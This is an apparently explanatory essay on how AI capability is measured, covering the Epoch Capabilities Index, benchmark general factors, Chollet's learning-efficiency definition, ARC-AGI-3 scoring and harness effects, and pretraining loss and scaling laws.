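Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1, and X has a difficulty of 140. Model A scores 73% on X, so its capability is 150. It scores 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is 160. Model B takes only Y and scores 50%, so its capability is 160, and it would probably score about 88% on X. In practice, nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that together best fit all the scores.

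The predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model with an ECI of 160 twice as capable as one with 80.

The effect of one extra ECI point on a model's score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model scoring about 50%, one more ECI point adds roughly 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

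Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on the index in November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), those two models now top the index. Google's best score in October was 166, for Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Under the formula, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would be a gap of about 4 percentage points on WeirdML and less than 1 on ARC-AGI, where both models should score above 99%. The lead equals about four months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models.

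How a system with an uneven profile is rated depends on how Epoch AI fits the formula to the data. On three benchmarks with the same known difficulty and slope, the original method, least squares, would give the uneven system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 the same capability as the even system with 0.6 on each, just as the arithmetic mean does. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. This method assumes that scores vary less by chance when the expected score is near 0 or 1, so a score of zero is strong evidence of low capability.

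No finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes 0 to 0.001 and 1 to 0.999 before fitting. If the three benchmarks also have a typical amount of noise, the uneven system now gets the capability of a model that should score about 0.31 on each. Changing the zero to 0.0001 instead would reduce this to about 0.18. Tim H (2026) raises the same problem for scores of 1 in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. But the switch made little difference to most real models. For those stronger than GPT-4, scores changed by about one point on average.

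### Does one factor explain the scores?

A single index is most useful if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. Human test scores show this pattern, which led Charles Spearman to propose the g-factor in 1904. Researchers often measure the pattern's strength by how much of the variation among test-takers is captured by the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. With five tests, it would capture 20% if the tests were unrelated and 60% if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. In people, the figure is typically 40–60%.

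*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a much higher figure for AI. Among 19 language models that had taken the same five benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, the first component captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, which found 66%.

Part of this pattern exists because newer models are better at everything. Similarly, height and reading ability are correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still captured 77% of the variance. A common factor therefore remains, but it may come from overlapping training data or the amount of compute, which could raise many scores at once. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call it general achievement rather than intelligence.

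Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a decline.

Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most of the correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of specialisation. But the calculation alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. The individual correlations are better evidence of specialisation. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level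 science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate-level science had a correlation of −0.80.

Evidence from the ECI also suggests one large factor and some smaller ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with one built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The ranking therefore depends little on the choice of benchmarks, at least over a wide range of models. Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Gemini models did the opposite.

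Epoch AI now also publishes separate scores for some fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, with 166 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but beat Astra on software with 167. (Astra's overall score later rose to 169, since estimates can change as Epoch AI adds results or revises its method.)

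The general factor describes how scores vary between models, so even a large one does not show that any particular model is general. If every model scored zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did for storing long-term memories, that test would have no effect on the factor. Krakauer notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count abilities, which is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether an AI is general.

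### Is generality a useful target?

Some researchers prefer grades to a continuous score. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) separates performance from breadth. Its levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. A "competent" AGI must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Grades are easy to understand and do not suggest false precision. But requiring competence on "most" tasks is itself a lenient rule for combining scores. The uneven system does well on two of the three tasks and fails the third completely, yet it could earn a higher grade than the even system. The top grade also has no upper limit, so it would not distinguish a system slightly better than the best human from one that is far better.

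*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality separately from autonomy, effectiveness and the complexity of an agent's goals. Separate grades help regulators, because a narrow system that acts without supervision poses different risks from a broad one that only answers questions. However, many pairs of agents can't be ranked overall, because each agent is ahead on a different property, as when two production curves cross.

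*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs. It says that abstract puzzles supposed to test intelligence do not predict performance on practical tasks such as summarising and coding. However, scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles rise steeply with the ECI, an index based on many kinds of benchmark, which is some evidence against this claim. Measuring generality also still requires evaluators to choose tasks. If they use four coding benchmarks and one translation benchmark, a system that is good at coding will look more general than one that is good at translation. Still, people can inspect a list of tasks and argue about what belongs on it, which is harder to do with a hidden trait such as intelligence.

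*AI Must Embrace Specialization* (2026) rejects generality as a goal. It argues that humans are specialised, and that developers should build systems that adapt quickly and surpass people at particular important tasks. Specialists can be valuable, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. But the no-free-lunch theorems do not show that specialists must outperform generalists, because they give every possible problem equal weight. Among leading language models, breadth does not seem to reduce performance on individual tasks much. Astra's scores for mathematics and software were six points apart, less than half a year's progress at the recent rate.

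A company might still prefer ten cheap specialists to one expensive generalist, particularly if software can send each task to the right one. The specialists and that software together form a general system, and a tester could score them as one. The ability to adapt quickly to many different tasks is also a form of generality, but a profile of a system's present scores does not measure how fast it gains new skills.

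## Efficiency at learning new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a chosen scope of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet rejects skill alone as a measure of intelligence because developers can give a system skill without making it more intelligent. They can write the solution into the program, or train the system on so many examples that new cases hardly differ from old ones. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also help with other things. A chess program may have no such abilities, since the intelligence was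 in its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of learning many new tasks. He accepts skill as the right measure of a system when the user only wants that task done.

In simplified form, the definition is:

intelligence = average over tasks of V × D / (P + E)

The terms refer to a task's "solution", which is the shortest program that performs at the required level.

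- V is the value the tester places on reaching that level.
- D is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution found neither in the system's starting state nor in the shortest program that does best on the training examples.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E is experience, the relevant information that the system receives in training and does not already have, divided by the length of the solution.

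The average covers every task in the scope and every likely course of training. V is the output, and P and E are the inputs. D adjusts the output for difficulty, much as diving scoring multiplies the judges' marks by the difficulty of the dive.

Suppose a card game has a solution of 1,000 bits, with V at 1 and D at 0.5. One system starts with 200 of those bits and learns the other 800 the first time it sees them. Its P is 0.2 and its E is 0.8, so it scores 0.5. Another system also starts with 200 bits but keeps forgetting what it sees, so it needs 2,300 bits of instruction. Its E is 2.3, so it scores 0.2. Both end up playing equally well. A program that contains the whole solution from the start plays just as well, but scores zero because its D is zero.

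The formula leaves out computation, as universal intelligence does, and Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk separately. Like other ratios of output to input, the formula doesn't show what more training would achieve.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as universal intelligence does. *Towards a Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a computable version, the g-index (short for generalisation index). The paper introduced a programming language that represents solutions to tasks from many fields as graphs of connected steps. The g-index measures performance by comparing a system's program with a reference program, and estimates how hard it is to generalise between tasks by comparing the tasks with one another. It combines these results so that a developer cannot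 get a high score merely by adding data and computing power.

The g-index provides a numerical measure of difficulty, which Chollet's formula requires but cannot produce. The measure's accuracy depends on how well the index compares programs. Two programs can share most of their steps even though one requires an insight that the other does not, and a correct program may look very different from the reference program. The index also excludes tasks that nobody can express in the index's programming language, and games with unknown rules are hard to include.

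### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to control priors instead of measuring them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly all people have from early life, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical.

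The test remained unsolved for years. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search, and in 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The winning competition score on it was 24% that year. In 2026, a system by Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, as EconoTimes described in *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

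Even here, developers may have found a way to raise a model's skill through extensive training. A model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, believes this has happened, intentionally or not (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much that material raised its score.

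### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and plan.

The designers tried to make each game new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Apart from some easy opening levels, they also rejected levels that random play would complete more than once in 10,000 tries. Completing one of the later levels therefore represents at least 13 bits of optimisation power relative to random play. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them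 finished it.

For each level that an AI completes, the score is:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of these players is even. If h is 10, an AI that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. To save money, the foundation stops leading models at five times the human median in its own tests, so the lowest score for a completed level in those tests is about 4%.

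ARC Prize caps the credit an AI can earn for using fewer actions than people, but it has described the cap in two ways. The formula in the paper caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%, while the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, match the text and give an AI at most 1.15 for a level. If the baseline is 20 actions, an AI that takes 18 has a squared ratio of 1.23 and receives 1.15.

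Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The score for the whole game is capped at 100%, so an AI that gets 115% on each of the first four levels and 80% on the last would have a weighted average of 103% but receive 100%. An AI must therefore finish every level to get 100%, but it doesn't have to match people on each one.

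The foundation deliberately introduced this leniency. It originally used the second-best human as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, under those rules, one unlucky early guess could dominate a player's result, and a person who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* links the score to Chollet's definition, describing intelligence as the rate at which an agent converts information from its environment into behaviour. The score uses the number of actions as a proxy for experience, E. The human baseline adjusts for difficulty, and the designers try to keep priors low by making the games unfamiliar. Actions are a rough unit, since one move may reveal the aim of the game and another nothing, but testers can count them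 the same way for people and machines.

Reasoning, tool use and other internal work do not count as actions, so a system can compute more to reduce the number of actions it needs, for instance by simulating the game before it moves. The foundation's leaderboard therefore plots cost on a separate axis. GPT-6 Astra's best run, in September 2026, cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers were paid $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 a game. Price is a crude measure of resources, but GPT-6 Astra cost about 17 times as much per game as the human testers, although it used no more actions than people.

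### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

From September, the foundation published results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The table also includes later scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results the foundation announced on 4 December.

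| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In its results list, the foundation reports 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That score is so far above 81.2% that it presumably came from an adapter.

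The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, an eightfold rise in less than two months.

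A single score also doesn't show whether a system fails levels or uses too many actions. A model could score 62.7% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching people on the levels it finishes and never finishing the hardest ones.

The results of 4 December also cover a separate competition, in which teams had to run their systems offline on limited hardware and publish their code. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using one graphics card and nine hours of running time. The system's agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which they can still consult when earlier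 moves no longer fit in the model's working context. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any one component.

### Where the system ends

GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points when the testers changed only the software around it, from the standard harness to an adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin reports that in cases the model solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. A tester who wants to compare outputs at equal inputs has to decide whether the harness is part of the system or one of the inputs.

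The foundation holds that official scores should measure general models, not the human ingenuity used to prepare them for one test. Its best evidence comes from a harness that researchers at Duke University built after studying only three of the games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves, so its score reflects only the skill of the human players.

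OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the standard harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score to 38.3%.

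The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that figure with Sol's official 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI had used the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official scores. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, so the settings tripled its score rather than quintupling it. The comparison also doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5.

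Chollet's reply, which The Decoder also reports, was more accommodating than the foundation's original policy. He still ruled out any harness made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided that it reports the settings and the cost. This is sensible, because a person who plays one of these games remembers their reasoning from move to move, and a model that has to forget its own after every move is doing a different task.

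Harness builders attribute more of the performance to the software around the model. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and concluded that system design can bring out performance that the model alone does not show. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same gain with a general-purpose harness and describes the difference as intelligence "left on the table".

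Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one such harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan moves. It scored about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without any change to the models. However, when Schema scored below 80 on a game, the team ran the game again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The team did not count the actions in the discarded attempt, although they were part of the experience the combined system had used.

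Chollet's formula works with either boundary, as long as the tester counts the harness's knowledge consistently. If the harness is part of the system, its knowledge counts as priors. An instruction to keep notes contains almost no information about any particular game, so it adds very little to P. Replayed human moves contain the whole solution, which reduces D to zero. A harness written after studying similar games lies in between, and nobody knows how to measure in bits how much knowledge it contributes. Until someone does, the practical rule is to settle on the harness before choosing the games, and to publish scores with and without it.

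The standard harness is still useful because it tests whether a model can decide what to write down, which matters in any job too long to fit in the model's working context. The gap between the table's two columns, 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and about 16 for Claude Fable 5.2, shows how much each model still depends on having its reasoning stored for it.

### Is pretraining experience?

A language model may be trained on trillions of words before it plays its first game, and whether those words count as experience depends on what the tester is measuring. If the system is the finished model, what it learned in pretraining is part of its starting state and belongs in P. If the system is the training method, the starting state is an untrained network and the text belongs in E. Both terms are in the denominator, but the choice still affects the score because D leaves out whatever the starting state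 contains. Chess skill learned in pretraining therefore counts toward the training method's score but not the finished model's.

Only relevant information counts towards P or E. Reading a million recipes adds nothing to either for a game about moving coloured blocks, unless the recipes shorten the solution. Having read a lot therefore does not by definition make language models inefficient learners. They look inefficient on tasks that their training text does teach, if they needed thousands of examples to learn what a child learns from ten.

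The ARC-AGI-3 score counts actions only from the first move of the game, for both people and machines, so it ignores earlier experience, including an adult tester's decades of life. That is fair only if the earlier experience helps little. Someone who already knew the rules could finish most levels in far fewer actions than a first-time player, because much of the baseline consists of exploration. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This could mean that it learns quickly or that it had practised on many similar games, and the action counts alone don't show which.

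The foundation makes specific practice harder by keeping most of its games private and deliberately unlike the public ones, but it cannot see what a company trained on. Some entrants disclose this. One of Frieder's two selected submissions for each competition track used weights from reinforcement learning, and the training used recordings of the same kind of agent at work. The system gained that experience before the test began, so the score does not account for it.

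Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of artificial general intelligence. The foundation did not claim it was proof. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, thinks the key question is how robustly the model can build a picture of an unfamiliar world. He expects it to do this best where answers are easy to check. The games suit such a system well because nothing changes between moves and it is clear when a level is complete.

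The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test AI on tasks that require new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027. It describes its target as the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. The series is therefore good at finding what models still cannot learn. It is less good at measuring growth, because a score of 50% on one version does not represent the same ability as 50% on the next.

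### A slow learner with great skill

A machine that could do every existing job better than any person, but needed ten lifetimes of practice to learn a new one, would score low on Chollet's definition. It would score higher on universal intelligence if its skills covered enough environments. Although calling such a machine unintelligent sounds odd, a society that relied on it entirely would be in trouble as soon as it needed a new kind of work done.

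People must each learn a skill for themselves, but software can be copied once it has been trained. If a machine needs 10,000 practice attempts to learn an operation and a surgeon needs 100, the surgeon is a hundred times as efficient. But if 1,000 copies of the machine then go to work, the training comes to ten attempts per copy, compared with 100 per surgeon. Which of them is more efficient therefore depends on whether experience is counted per learner or per worker.

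Learning efficiency matters more when practice is hard to get. A system that learns to write programs can practise on millions of them, with a computer to check each attempt, so an inefficient learner with enough computing power can still become excellent. But in the first week of a new epidemic, doctors may have only a few dozen cases to learn from, and running more copies of an AI system does not produce more cases.

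## Prediction error as a measure of intelligence and its cost in compute

Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 measure a language model after all of its training, with a harness around it. Developers can also measure a model straight after pretraining, when all it can do is predict text. Its pretraining loss is its average error in predicting text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Developers have to choose the text for this measure, but they don't have to choose tasks or goals.

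### Prediction and compression

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The tester does this for each word, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

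| Next word | Probability | Loss | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.32 bits |
| like | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 bit |
| chocolate | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 bits |

The average loss is 1.54. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 4.6, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

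The last column shows why prediction is equivalent to compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model. The sender can use short codes for words to which the model assigns high probability, and the receiver can use the model to decode them. The best code uses −log₂p bits for a word with probability p, so these three words take about 6.6 bits, compared with 152 as ordinary text at eight bits a letter. Conversely, a code that uses n bits for a word implies a probability of 2⁻ⁿ for it.

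*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) builds on this equivalence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, and most other AI methods as ways of using the resulting intelligence.

Good prediction can require understanding. A model that assigns a high probability to the last line of a new proof has probably followed the argument. But such lines make up a tiny share of most text, and the loss is an average over every token, so two models could have the same loss even if one is better at punctuation and the other at proofs.

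### Scaling laws as production functions

A scaling law for pretraining is a production function that researchers fit to the losses from many training runs. The inputs are compute, text and the model's parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Loss measures the output, and lower loss is better. A chart from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, shows loss falling as a power of compute, data and the number of parameters.

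For compute alone, a simple version is:

L = E + k / C^α

L is the loss and C is compute. Researchers estimate k and α from the data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can fully predict what someone will write next.

Suppose E and k are both 0.5 and α is 0.1.

| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.103 |
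| 100 | 0.815 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.751 | 0.065 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining gap between prediction error and its floor. Returns diminish quickly, because the first reduction takes 9 units of compute and the third, which is smaller, takes 900.

A common version has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the amount of text, D:

L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

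Adding parameters shrinks the second term but leaves the third unchanged. Parameters and text therefore can't fully substitute for each other. Increasing either one requires more compute.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods reach the same loss with less compute. The formula can include this as a multiplier, A:

L = E + k / (A × C)^α

A is algorithmic efficiency, the counterpart of total factor productivity, and A × C is effective compute. In the example, a method with an A of 10 needs 10 units of compute to reach a loss of 0.815, while the original method needs 100.

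A newer flagship model usually has both more compute and better methods than an older one, so comparing the two does not reveal A. To separate the effects of compute and methods, researchers train models with the old and new methods at several compute budgets and measure how much less compute the new methods need for the same result. Outsiders can rarely do this for leading models. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted its losses against training compute, since a plot against dates mixes the effects of compute and methods.

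Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran the experiment with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models with combinations of the two. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better models and training methods had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

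The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain across all developers between October 2022 and March 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. The rates are similar, but Mertens and colleagues used finished models, so their figure also includes improvements after pretraining.

Patel and Han doubt that their split between data and methods applies to large models. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of text matters a lot, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, because older designs became unstable or ran out of memory. A single value of A cannot describe this gain, because a new design might save no compute on a small run and be the only one that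 works on a large run, just as the ranking of systems P and R reversed as compute increased.

Researchers also disagree about how much of AI's progress comes from efficiency. Mertens and colleagues credited compute with most of GPT-4.5's performance. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disagrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan holds that better algorithms account for most recent gains, so loss is a much better guide to a model's ability than its training compute.

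Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Laws in California and New York use that number to define frontier models. Both views may be right, because GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model from early 2025 and the Claude models are more recent. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. Most of that use is not counted in the compute for a single training run.

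### OpenAI's figures and its proposal

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models (before any reinforcement learning). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model reached 0.732. The geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. In 机器之心's summary of the case for using loss, loss reflects many abilities in one number, saturates more slowly than benchmarks, and may give early warning of untested abilities. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

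The chart sets abilities beside levels of loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has fallen as models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But people could match abilities to levels of loss only afterwards. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A scaling law can forecast the next model's loss, but a regulator would want to know what that model could do.

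*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to tests of particular dangers, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think the comparison problem is easy to solve, because a third party could build a single test set for all companies.

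### What can be compared

OpenAI measured its losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training, while Anthropic used its own code. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 does not show that it predicts better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss was 0.761, because Anthropic's code may be more repetitive. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, but even the slopes are not fully comparable, since the same improvement in a model can lower its loss by different amounts on different text.

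Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models compress a line of code equally well, with a total loss of 2.4. If one splits the line into three tokens and the other into four, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer on average, the change could have hidden some progress and made the early trend look too flat.

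The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. One of his criticisms was that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open models' losses on web pages, code and other text were strongly correlated. This is some reassurance, but OpenAI's test set is small and private, and Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

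### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI published losses for 13 models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

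Scaling laws instead predict that if compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall will be smaller than the last, as in the example with tenfold increases. If the floor and the exponent stay the same, a sevenfold acceleration requires effective compute to grow more than seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A company whose effective compute had been doubling every year would need to increase it more than a hundredfold every year. It might do this with larger training runs, better data, better methods or all three, and AI systems may have helped to find some of the methods.

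An acceleration this large is easier to explain if the earlier rate was unusually low. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it was, because OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. About five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training run. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to improve on.

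The losses of OpenAI's earlier models fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is between METR's two rates.

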